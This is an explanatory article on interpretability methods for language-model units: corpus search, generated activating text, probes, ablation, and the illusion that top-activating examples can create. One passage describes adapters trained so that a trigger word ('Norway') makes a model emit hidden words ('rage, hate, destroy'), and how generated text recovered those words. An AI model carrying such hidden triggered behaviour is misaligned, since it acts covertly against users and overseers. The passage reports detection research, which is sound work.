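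The readable and garbled texts both come from runs on unit 5 in layer 10, which responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The constructed texts also showed that the unit responds strongly to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie example, if". Some of these are rare in a corpus, but a user could easily type "exmaple", so constructed inputs shouldn't all be dismissed. At a cross-entropy of 4, constructed texts still produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the highest-activating texts from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

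That advantage isn't general. Thompson and colleagues also took 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for text whose activations aligned with them. With no limit on cross-entropy, constructed text did better than the best text from 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they kept only constructed texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus text did slightly better, which means that much of the extra activation for these directions came from using text unlike ordinary language.

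The search is also unreliable and slow. Across 60 runs on the "example" unit, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated texts activate this unit up to about 5, so an analyst who relied on a single run that found only low activations could name it wrongly. Each run took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. At that rate, one run for each of the 458,752 neurons in the Llama collection would take almost three years. Corpus search covered them all in about 12 hours, though the two timings come from different hardware and different models. The method therefore suits a few units that an analyst already cares about.

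*ContextBench* (2025) is a benchmark for comparing how well methods of constructing text activate chosen sparse autoencoder features while keeping the text natural.

### Training a model to write the examples

The cost per unit falls sharply if a model learns to write the examples. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained such a generator for Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model. It takes a direction in the residual stream, the vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to, and writes text that should produce activations in that direction. Each text $x$ gets the score

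$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\big(v, h_t(x)\big)$$

where $v$ is the direction and $h_t(x)$ is the original model's activation at token $t$ in layer 42.

The generator starts as a copy of the model. It first trains on 8 million pairs of directions and texts, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for writing texts with high scores. Once trained, it writes 64 texts for a new direction in 3.35 seconds of processor time, while GCG takes 274.5 seconds to write one.

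Its output is no longer word salad. An independent model, Gemma-4-31B, assigned the texts a slightly higher probability than the real passages that the target activations came from. A language model acting as judge rated them at least as coherent as those passages in 67 per cent of pairs. They also matched the target activations well. The best of eight had an average cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.57 for the best passage in a corpus of 10 million tokens. (For this comparison, De Schamphelaere and colleagues first subtracted the average activation from every vector.)

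For sparse autoencoder features the results are more mixed. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested 512 features that the generator had not seen in training. They counted a feature as activated if its activation passed the autoencoder's threshold, and compared the generator's best text with the best passage from the same 10-million-token corpus:

| Texts written per feature | Best text activates the feature | Best text beats the top corpus activation | Median ratio to the top corpus activation |
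|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 14% | 0.72 |
| 8 | 89% | 31% | 0.88 |
| 64 | 94% | 46% | 0.97 |

The percentages are probabilities averaged over the features. Counting features by their expected best activation from eight texts gives almost the same figures, 89 and 30 per cent. For most features, then, even a modest corpus contained a stronger example than the generator's best of eight. Choi and colleagues searched 10 billion tokens of web text, a thousand times as many, and a corpus that large would presumably contain a stronger example for even more features. GCG was not run on these features, so there may also be stronger inputs that the generator doesn't find.

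The generator does worst on rare features, where constructed text should be most useful. For the quarter of features least often active in the corpus, the best of eight texts activated the feature 62 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 98 per cent for the other three quarters.

The same 512 features were used to test whether activation is a good criterion. A language model described each feature from either the 16 corpus passages or the 16 generated texts that activated it most. A judge then used the description to predict which of 40 new corpus passages would activate the feature. Accuracy was 0.81 with descriptions based on corpus passages and 0.68 with those based on generated texts; guessing would give 0.50. The descriptions based on generated texts were too narrow. With them, the judge correctly rejected 99 per cent of the passages that did not activate the feature but recognised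 only 38 per cent of those that did, compared with 71 per cent with the corpus-based descriptions.

Two of the published examples make the point well:

| Feature | Highest activation, generated | Highest activation, corpus | Accuracy, generated | Accuracy, corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68830, scientific findings | 16.98 | 15.71 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 39321, "perpetuate" | 25.06 | 26.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

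For two features, the source of text with the higher activation led to the worse description. For feature 68830, that source was the generated texts. Nearly all of them were variations on an analysis that identified dozens of known compounds, and the description repeated that template. The corpus passages varied more and led to a broader description about reporting discoveries. For feature 39321, the generated texts had the lower activation and led to the better description. De Schamphelaere and colleagues picked both features from cases where one source clearly did better, so these examples don't show how often this happens.

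The test favours the corpus examples in some ways, since the passages that the judge had to classify also came from a corpus, and the 16 corpus examples contained almost twice as much text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues did not run the reverse test, with generated texts as the items to classify. They suspect that the generated texts are too similar, because training rewards the single best match rather than variety. Choosing 16 varied texts from the 64 raised accuracy only to 0.69, perhaps because all 64 illustrate the same aspect of the feature. This would also explain why fluency didn't solve the problem, since 16 readable texts on one narrow theme still don't show the full range of what activates a feature.

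Generated texts did better than corpus passages on steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A judge saw eight texts and tried to pick the concept from ten candidates. It picked correctly for 96 per cent of 334 text concepts with generated texts and for 61 per cent with corpus passages.

The generator also did much better on directions from adapters, which are small add-ons to the model. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained each adapter to make the model produce a few specific words after a trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". They then took the direction that each adapter writes into the residual stream and looked for text that would reveal those words. For adapters triggered by ordinary words, 85 per cent of the generated texts contained at least one of the hidden words, compared with 2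 per cent of the corpus passages. Yet the generated texts matched the directions slightly less well, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.066 against 0.088 for the corpus passages, so an analyst who ranked all the texts by cosine would have favoured the corpus passages. The generator presumably draws on knowledge of such directions that the score doesn't capture.

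## How corpus analysis differs from probing

Corpus search and input optimisation both start from a unit and look for text that activates it. Probing starts from a concept already labelled in the text, and the analyst trains a probe to predict that label from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new text, the activations contain some information about the concept, and the probe's weights suggest which units carry it.

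### A linear probe

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. At a token where unit $i$ has activation $a_i$, it estimates the probability that the token has the concept as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_i w_i a_i)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ to fit the labels, and leaves the language model unchanged. For the two units from the invented captions about the girl and the dog, suppose training on possessive pronouns gives unit 1 a weight of 10 and unit 2 a weight of −1, and sets $b$ to −5. At "her", the activations are 0.9 and 0.1, so the sum is 3.9 and the probability is 0.98. At "hair", both activations are 0.3, so the sum is −2.3 and the probability is 0.09. Analysts usually rank units by absolute weight, so unit 1 comes first.

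These weights depend on the scale of the activations. If unit 1's activations were ten times as large, a weight of 1 would have the same effect, and the two units would rank equally. Sajjad and colleagues note that the spread of activations differs greatly between layers, and suggest standardising each unit's activations before training.

Training usually also penalises large weights. If $p_t$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of token $t$, training minimises

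$$-\sum_t \log p_t + \lambda_1 \sum_i |w_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i w_i^2$$

An L1 penalty (lasso) uses only the absolute values, an L2 penalty (ridge) only the squares, and an elastic net both. Suppose two units respond only to possessive pronouns, one with an activation of 1.1 and the other with 1, and together they have to add 4 to the sum. The cheapest weights are:

| Penalty | Stronger unit | Weaker unit |
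|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3.64 | 0 |
| L2 | 1.99 | 1.81 |

L1 regularization puts all the weight on the stronger unit, because that unit contributes the most for a given amount of weight. L2 regularization splits the weight between the two units, because squaring penalizes one large weight more than two medium ones. An elastic net can keep both units and still set the weights of irrelevant units to zero.

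Under L1, the weaker unit ranks the same as units unrelated to pronouns, although its top contexts would all end in a pronoun. Under L2, by contrast, if the prediction depends on 20 units together, each gets a small weight, and all of them could rank below a single unit that matters less than the group.

### What each method can find

A probe combines the activations of all the units, so it can find a concept that no single unit tracks. Suppose one unit responds to possessive pronouns and plural nouns, and another responds only to plural nouns. Subtracting the second activation from the first leaves a clean signal for possessive pronouns, so the probe gives the two units equal and opposite weights. These weights predict the label well, but an analyst who ranks units by absolute weight will list the plural-noun unit among the possessive-pronoun units, although no possessive pronoun activates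 it. An analyst who looked at the contexts that activate this unit most would see that it responds to plural nouns instead.

| | Reading top contexts | Neuron search | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | a unit | a labelled concept | a labelled concept |
| Needs labels | no | yes | yes |
| Can find a concept that nobody listed | yes | no | no |
| Groups of units | scores each unit alone | scores each unit alone | weighs units jointly |
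| Human effort | reading contexts for every unit | labelling the corpus once | labelling the corpus once |
| Typical error | seeing a theme in a few examples | relying on an unsuitable measure or threshold | crediting the model with what the probe learned |

Readers can see a theme in contexts that don't share one, much as a probe can learn the task itself. Unit 875 in VISUAL got its name from five contexts, only two of which clearly fit. Researchers who use probes have a standard control for probes learning the task. A similar control for corpus analysis would be to mix in lists of randomly chosen contexts and count how often readers name a theme for those too.

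### When the probe learns the task

A probe's high accuracy is ambiguous, because a large enough probe with enough training data can learn the labels from any representation that still identifies the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it occurred, and trained probes to predict these tags. Grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

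A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control task. (Na and colleagues use the same name for something different, a property of a unit.) Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an LSTM model that reads sentences in both directions:

| Probe | Representation | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
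| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | untrained network on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so nearly all of the extra capacity goes into memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units removes much of this memorising with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably reduce memorising.

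Probes on the untrained network score nearly as well as probes on ELMo's second layer, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang point to the difference in selectivity, and argue that probes on the second layer rely less on recognising individual words and more on something the model learned in training.

Control tasks also have a weakness. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the worst of the probes compared there, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Accuracy on random tags depends on the representation as well as the probe, though it is usually attributed to the probe alone. The tag depends on the word, so the probe has to get the word from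 the representation. A representation that makes words easy to identify will therefore raise control accuracy for any probe. I would read selectivity as a property of a probe and a representation together.

A control can sometimes rule out the possibility that a probe's accuracy comes from its own capacity. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on labels shuffled between sequences. On parity, where guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, the control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

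### Where the methods meet

Corpus analysis and probing overlap. Neuron search, a form of corpus analysis, starts from a labelled concept as a probe does, and differs only in having no classifier. Sajjad and colleagues compare methods on seven attributes, including input, output, scalability and the need for labels, and give neuron search and linear probes the same entry for all seven.

Whether a method uses a classifier is partly a matter of description. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) proposed a ranking called Probeless. For a concept with two values, such as singular and plural, it ranks units by the absolute difference between their mean activations for the two. The signed differences are, up to a constant factor, the weights of a simple linear classifier that assigns each token to the value whose mean activations are closest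 to the token's own. A trained probe also adjusts each unit's weight for what the other units already contribute.

In their preprint, Kádár and colleagues used a probe to choose units and then read the units' contexts. For each pathway they trained a logistic regression to predict the dependency label of the current word. Its inputs were the hidden activations and n-grams from a window of up to four words. For "dog" in "the nice dog", these included "dog", "nice dog" and "the nice dog". The n-grams were there to absorb whatever the words themselves reveal about the label, so that a unit would get a large coefficient only if it added something. For each label, Kádár and colleagues took the five units with the largest absolute coefficients and looked up their top contexts:

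| Label | Pathway | Some of one unit's top contexts |
|---|---|---|
| poss (possessive) | TEXTUAL | "dog sticking his", "is brushing her", "child brushing their" |
| num (number) | TEXTUAL | "woman holding two", "playing with two", "group of three" |
| cc (coordinating conjunction) | VISUAL | "a waterway and", "for construction or", "some rocks and" |
| advcl (adverbial clause) | TEXTUAL | "serious while playing", "standing and playing", "couch while playing" |

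The possessive unit is a little odd, since the n-grams should already have covered "his", "her" and "their". Kádár and colleagues concede that some units seem to offer only lexical cues. If the regression penalised large weights, it may have favoured this unit because one weight on a unit that covers all three pronouns incurs a smaller penalty than a separate weight for each.

It's worth reading a unit's contexts as well as its coefficient. The adverbial-clause unit's coefficient suggests that it responds to a grammatical function, but its contexts include "standing and playing", which isn't an adverbial clause. The unit seems to respond instead to the word "playing", which often opens adverbial clauses in captions.

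### Comparing six rankings

Fan and colleagues compared two corpus-based rankings, Probeless and intersection over union, with four based on probes. Three of the probes were linear, with L1, L2 and elastic-net penalties. The fourth was a Gaussian classifier, which assumes activations follow a bell curve and repeatedly adds the unit that helps most. They tested the rankings on part-of-speech tags, semantic tags and phrase boundaries in BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual model XLM-R.

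Nobody knows the true list of units for a concept, so researchers usually judge a ranking by training a new classifier on its top units. Fan and colleagues show that this is a poor test. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, a classifier trained on 100 random units had an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the top 100 units from Probeless. Fan and colleagues instead combine the rankings from different methods by voting. A unit gets points from each method that ranks it near the top, with more points for higher ranks, and the point totals determine a joint list. A method's NeuronVote score is the intersection over union of its own list and the joint list.

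| Ranking | New classifier's accuracy on the top 30 units | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Elastic net | – | 0.51 |
| L1 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Intersection over union | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| L2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Gaussian | – | 0.17 |
| Random units | 0.81 | 0.02 |

The L2 probe has the best accuracy but a low vote. Fan and colleagues argue that accuracy favours rankings from similar classifiers, and that L2 tends to select correlated units with redundant information.

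Probeless, which uses a difference in means, agreed much better with the elastic net, a probe, than with intersection over union. It also shared up to 55 per cent of its top units with L1. So whether a method trains a classifier is a poor guide to which units it will find. Probeless was also steadier across layers. Between layers 6 and 12 of BERT, its vote score fell from 0.55 to 0.52, while the elastic net's fell from 0.54 to 0.39.

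Only the best pairs agree that closely. Probeless has an average overlap of 0.27 with the other methods, measured as intersection over union, which for two lists of equal length means sharing roughly 42 per cent of the units. The vote can also favour methods that resemble each other, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. L1 and the elastic net, for example, share a penalty, so each partly raises the other's score. Probeless's win is more convincing because it involves no training. Still, it and the linear probes all reward units that separate the labels well, so they could all be wrong about which units matter to the model.

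### Encoded information and used information

Corpus analysis and probing both relate text to a unit's activation, but neither measures how the model uses that activation. If a unit's top contexts are all past-tense verbs and a probe can read tense from it perfectly, setting all of the unit's outgoing weights to zero would change neither result, although the unit could no longer affect the rest of the network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes a property, but this doesn't show that the model uses the property.

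Antverg and Belinkov tested the difference in multilingual BERT. They first separated the quality of a ranking from the quality of the probe used to evaluate it, by running each probe with the other methods' rankings, reversed rankings and random ones across 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In about half of them, one probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its own best units. The better probe was often the Gaussian one and otherwise the linear one. The Gaussian probe was also less selective, so part of its success probably came from memorising words.

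The researchers then changed the activations of top-ranked units and let the rest of the model predict the word. A change counted as successful if it altered only the target attribute of the word. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" counted, but changing it to "make" or "prepared" did not.

Ablation, the standard intervention, worked badly. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 to zero without any effect on the output. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", or stray punctuation. What worked was moving each unit towards its typical value for the other label:

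$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \alpha_i\,\big(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\big)$$

Here $q_i(z)$ is the unit's mean activation for the current value, such as present tense, and $q_i(z')$ is its mean for the new value. The factor $\alpha_i$ is larger for units higher in the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless units changed 49 per cent of the predictions, and 37 per cent of all predictions changed in the intended way. Ablating the same 50 units changed 1 per cent of the predictions, with 0 per cent changing in the intended way.

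The results for layer 12 show how the rankings compare. Each cell gives the share of predictions that changed as intended, and the number of units shifted by the point where shifting more brought little improvement:

| Attribute | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51%, 60 units | 41%, 120 units | 46%, 30 units |
| Spanish number | 23%, 150 units | 16%, 140 units | 40%, 80 units |
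| Spanish gender | 26%, 130 units | 16%, 110 units | 35%, 60 units |

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select units that the model uses, and that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not the same. The general conclusion seems right, since the Gaussian ranking was the best of the three at small probing tasks but came last here.

I'm less sure about the advantage of Probeless. The intervention moves each unit by a multiple of the difference between its means, and Probeless picks the units where that difference is largest, so it produces a larger total shift with the same number of units. A fairer test would match the total size of the shift. When Antverg and Belinkov repeated the experiment in XLM-R, the linear probe did about as well as Probeless.

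### What ablation can miss

The hundreds of units that BERT could lose without consequence are not necessarily useless, because units can be redundant. An analyst would have to ablate redundant units together to see their effect, and a layer of 768 units has 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples. *Refit the Probe* makes a similar point about directions in activation space in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

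The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on the choice of outcome. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) recounts that one earlier study found little correlation between how selective a unit was for a class and how much the network's overall performance fell without it. A later study found that the effect on individual classes could be large even when the overall effect was small. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that ablating class-specific units in an audio model affected classification more than ablating random ones, but accuracy improved for two music genres, country and pop. The units' class labels alone would not have predicted whether ablation raised or lowered accuracy.

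Units that encode grammar may also matter less to a model's performance than units linguists would not usually look for. Sajjad and colleagues report such a result from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which ranked a model's units once without labels and once by how well they encoded linguistic concepts. Performance depended more on the top units from the ranking without labels. Many of these units tracked position in the sentence, conjunctions or punctuation.

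### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) combined probing, reading text and intervention to find the best-known single unit in a language model. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which were not labeled as positive or negative.

They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to classify reviews by sentiment from the model's state after the last byte. One unit's contribution stood out. On film reviews from IMDB, its final activations formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent using all 4,096 units.

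Next they coloured each character in the reviews by the unit's value there, much as Karpathy and colleagues had done with their quotation cell. The value rose and fell with the sentiment of the passage, so the unit was not just reacting to something at the end of the review. The six reviews they show were chosen at random, but from a set of 100 selected for high contrast.

Finally, Radford and colleagues fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model generated text. At 1 it wrote reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints about broken products. Some of the negative reviews still contain positive sentences, and one opens with "Great little item". Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training data, which has over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The experiment shows that the unit's value influences what the model writes, which neither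 the probe nor the coloured text could show.

They also inferred that this one unit holds almost all of the model's information about sentiment, because the other 4,095 improve accuracy by only 0.58 points. That doesn't follow, because units that add little to what the sentiment unit provides could still contain most of the same information, as Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) found in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. Removing the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs made only a marginal difference and sometimes helped, and a classifier using 100 random units did better than one using the sentiment unit alone.

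This is compatible with the generation experiment, because the unit can affect the output while many other units carry the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest tested where sentiment is encoded by removing the unit from a classifier, while Radford and colleagues tested what the unit does by changing it inside the model. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* later found that in a range of models a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment, and confirmed by intervention that this direction affects the models' behaviour. A direction usually combines many units, so a search for one sentiment unit in those models could easily miss it.

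### Predicting what the model does

Recent work has begun to judge both methods by interventions instead of classifier accuracy. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) tests a ranking of units for each emotion. Setting the top two to four units in each layer to zero sharply reduced the model's emotion score, which measures how far its internal state points in that emotion's direction. Zeroing up to 128 units per layer reduced the score little more. The experiment shows that a few units per layer largely determine this internal score, but it doesn't show how much zeroing them would change the model's text.

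Probes can also predict the result of an intervention. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that read hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning and predicted whether patching a state, which means copying it into another run, would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. To control for this, other probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases. Their area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, was higher by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

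This is better evidence than accuracy on part-of-speech tags, because the label is something that happens when the model runs. But the experiment doesn't show that probes predict behaviour better than inspecting units would, because it didn't include inspecting units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace the circuits behind the model's behaviour. This is a new reason to take single units seriously in causal work. The two methods could be compared directly by giving an analyst a unit's top contexts, giving a probe the same unit's activations, and having both predict which outputs will change when the unit is ablated.

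## When the strongest contexts mislead

Analysts rarely write out the inference that takes them from a list of top contexts to a name for the unit. It runs as follows:

1. The unit's top contexts share a concept.
2. The corpus is varied enough that another corpus would show the same concept.
3. The unit's weaker activations follow the same concept.
4. High activation marks what matters about the unit.
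5. Therefore the unit detects the concept.

In their preprint, Kádár and colleagues state only the premise about high activation. An analyst who names a possessive-pronoun unit from its top captions makes three assumptions that reading those captions does not test: that novels or court records would produce a similar list, that pronouns also account for activations half as strong, and that the model relies on the unit's highest values.

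### One BERT unit, three themes

Different corpora can suggest different names for the same unit. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT-base: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. For each sentence they kept the final layer's vector for the classification token, a common stand-in for the whole sentence. Each of the vector's 768 numbers is a unit, so a unit has one activation per sentence. Unit 221 had a clear theme in each of these three corpora:

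| Corpus | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | they ask what a song means, such as "Angel" or "Mad World" |
| Wikipedia question-answering passages | they open with a date and report an event |
| Novels | a character takes something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat |

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues gave annotators lists of ten sentences. Some lists held the top sentences for a randomly chosen unit, and some held ten random sentences. Others held the top sentences for a random direction, which is a mixture of all 768 units with random weights. The annotators knew which corpus a list came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Two of them judged each list:

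| Sentences in the list | Lists | Both found a theme | Neither did | They disagreed | Sentences fitting a theme, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a unit | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.1 |

Across the four corpora, each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct themes. This average is rough because only five of the 25 lists for units came from Quora, so at most five units had lists from all four corpora. Random directions, which are mixtures of units, produced themes about as often as the units did, even though there is little reason to expect training to give a random mixture a meaning of its own.

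### Where the themes come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing themes to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences with similar content have similar vectors, so they form clusters, and each corpus occupies its own part of the space. A linear classifier could classify sentences by corpus with high accuracy.

Suppose a model represented each sentence as only two numbers, the first being the activation of the unit under study. In one corpus, the sentences that activate the unit most are questions about songs, clustered around (0.9, 0.8). In another, they are dated events, clustered around (0.9, −0.8). Each group has a clear theme, but the theme depends on both numbers, and sentences don't become steadily more about songs as the first number rises. A random direction will also point towards the edge of some cluster, which would explain why the sentences that score highest along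 it share a theme.

To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the similarities among a unit's top sentences with those between each top sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. If the top sentences are just a cluster, the two distributions should overlap. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for lists with a theme and 0.010 for lists without one (p = 0.0004). They conclude that the themes come primarily from clusters. The difference supports a role for clusters, but the overlaps are too small to justify "primarily", and the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level in two of the four corpora.

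They also found that units do follow some properties of text across corpora. They took 915 words common to all four, divided each unit's activations into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In single corpora, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of pairs of a unit and a word, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. The frequency rose in all four corpora, or fell in all four, for 1.6 per cent of pairs. Given the figures for single corpora, less than 0.1 per cent would be expected if the corpora were unrelated. The words most often involved include "can", "is" and "that". A gradual change in the frequency of "that" is very hard to notice in a list of ten sentences, because the sentences usually have something more conspicuous in common.

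These experiments cover one vector per sentence in one model's final layer. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked two earlier layers only informally, and think the illusion also occurs there. They left activations at individual words for later work. The result also matters less for a network with a narrow purpose. Imaginet learned from captions, so its response to novels is of little interest. But BERT learned from books and Wikipedia, and people use it on all kinds of text, so a name based only on Quora questions leaves out most of what the unit does.

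### Whether a more varied corpus helps

One response is to search more varied text. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) give this as one of two reasons why their work in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* may avoid the illusion. They took their prompts from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. Each of the 50 sets of top prompts whose origin they report came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and 37 came from three to five.

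Neo and colleagues' other reason is that they studied "next-token neurons", whose output weights point towards the embedding of one token. When such a neuron is highly active, the model usually predicts that token. They argue that these neurons are more likely to behave consistently across contexts than the units Bolukbasi and colleagues studied.

A neuron's output weights are good evidence of what it contributes to the prediction, and they don't depend on any corpus, but they don't show what activates it. In GPT-2 Large, one attention head activates the "number" neuron in phrases such as "peaked at number one", and another activates it in "passport number". On a corpus of music journalism, the neuron's top contexts could easily all be about chart positions. The argument also covers only neurons with a strong link to one token. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could return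 if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text, and that they studied only the strongest activations.

It's better to keep a separate list of top sentences for each corpus than to pool the corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the range of a unit's ten highest activations between pairs of corpora, and the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the other 62 per cent, all ten top sentences from one corpus activated the unit more than any sentence from the other. Merging those two corpora would produce a top ten from the first corpus alone, and the theme found in the second would disappear.

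A name can also change through bad luck in sampling. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value. One of the scores is the area under the ROC curve, here the chance that an input with the concept activates the unit more than one without it. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error is at most

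$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $\rho$ is the share with the concept. To guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, an analyst needs about 740 inputs if half of them have the concept, but about 185,000 if one in a thousand does. These are worst-case figures, and a search through many candidate concepts needs still more data.

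Yan and colleagues also resample the data many times, repeat the search for the best concept each time, and report a set of plausible concepts instead of one. They developed this procedure for vision models, but it would work for text too. Both the formula and the resampling assume that the sample comes from the text of interest. An analyst who resampled Quora questions a thousand times would probably get songs nearly every time for unit 221, but wouldn't learn what activates the unit in novels.

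Analysts can sometimes use a model's weights, rather than a corpus search, to find what activates a neuron. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the combined output of several first-layer attention heads in GPT-2 Small as a linear summary of the surrounding text, using the weights and one calibration text. This method uncovered hundreds of neurons that respond to general properties of the context, including some that the calibration text never activated. So far it covers only the first layer.

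### Themes without training

People are quick to find themes. The six annotators in the BERT experiment found between 0.56 and 1.6 themes per list on average, so a unit's apparent meaning depended partly on who read its list. Hiding from annotators which lists are real is an easy precaution. *Softmax Linear Units*, Anthropic's study of a transformer with a modified activation function, used randomised and blinded experiments to measure how many neurons appeared interpretable.

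The same sentence can also appear in many units' lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of BERT's 768 units, and the 1 per cent of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48 per cent of all places in the lists. A theme based on such sentences reflects the sentences more than the unit. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10 per cent, so unusual sentences weren't its main cause.

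A theme in a feature's activating examples may have nothing to do with what the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model wrote a description based on the feature's activating examples, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. In a control where each occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, scores fell almost to chance.

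The descriptions had to predict activations correctly, so imagined patterns can't explain these scores. A random network starts from the same vector every time it reads "dog", so a feature can activate on "dog" reliably, and have an accurate description, even if the network has learned nothing about dogs.

Heap and colleagues looked for this by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. Entropy is zero if all the activation falls on one token, and 3 bits if it divides equally among eight. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. A list whose contexts all end in the same word is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept. A random network would be less likely to reproduce the caption unit for a vehicle followed by a verb of travel.

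The overlap isn't universal. Heap and colleagues report that such scores did separate trained from random one-layer transformers in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). In Heap and colleagues' own experiments, random versions of the smaller Pythia models also scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, they froze the encoder's random directions, which largely determine what activates each feature, and trained only the activation threshold and the decoder directions, which rebuild the model's activations. In another, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting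 points. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

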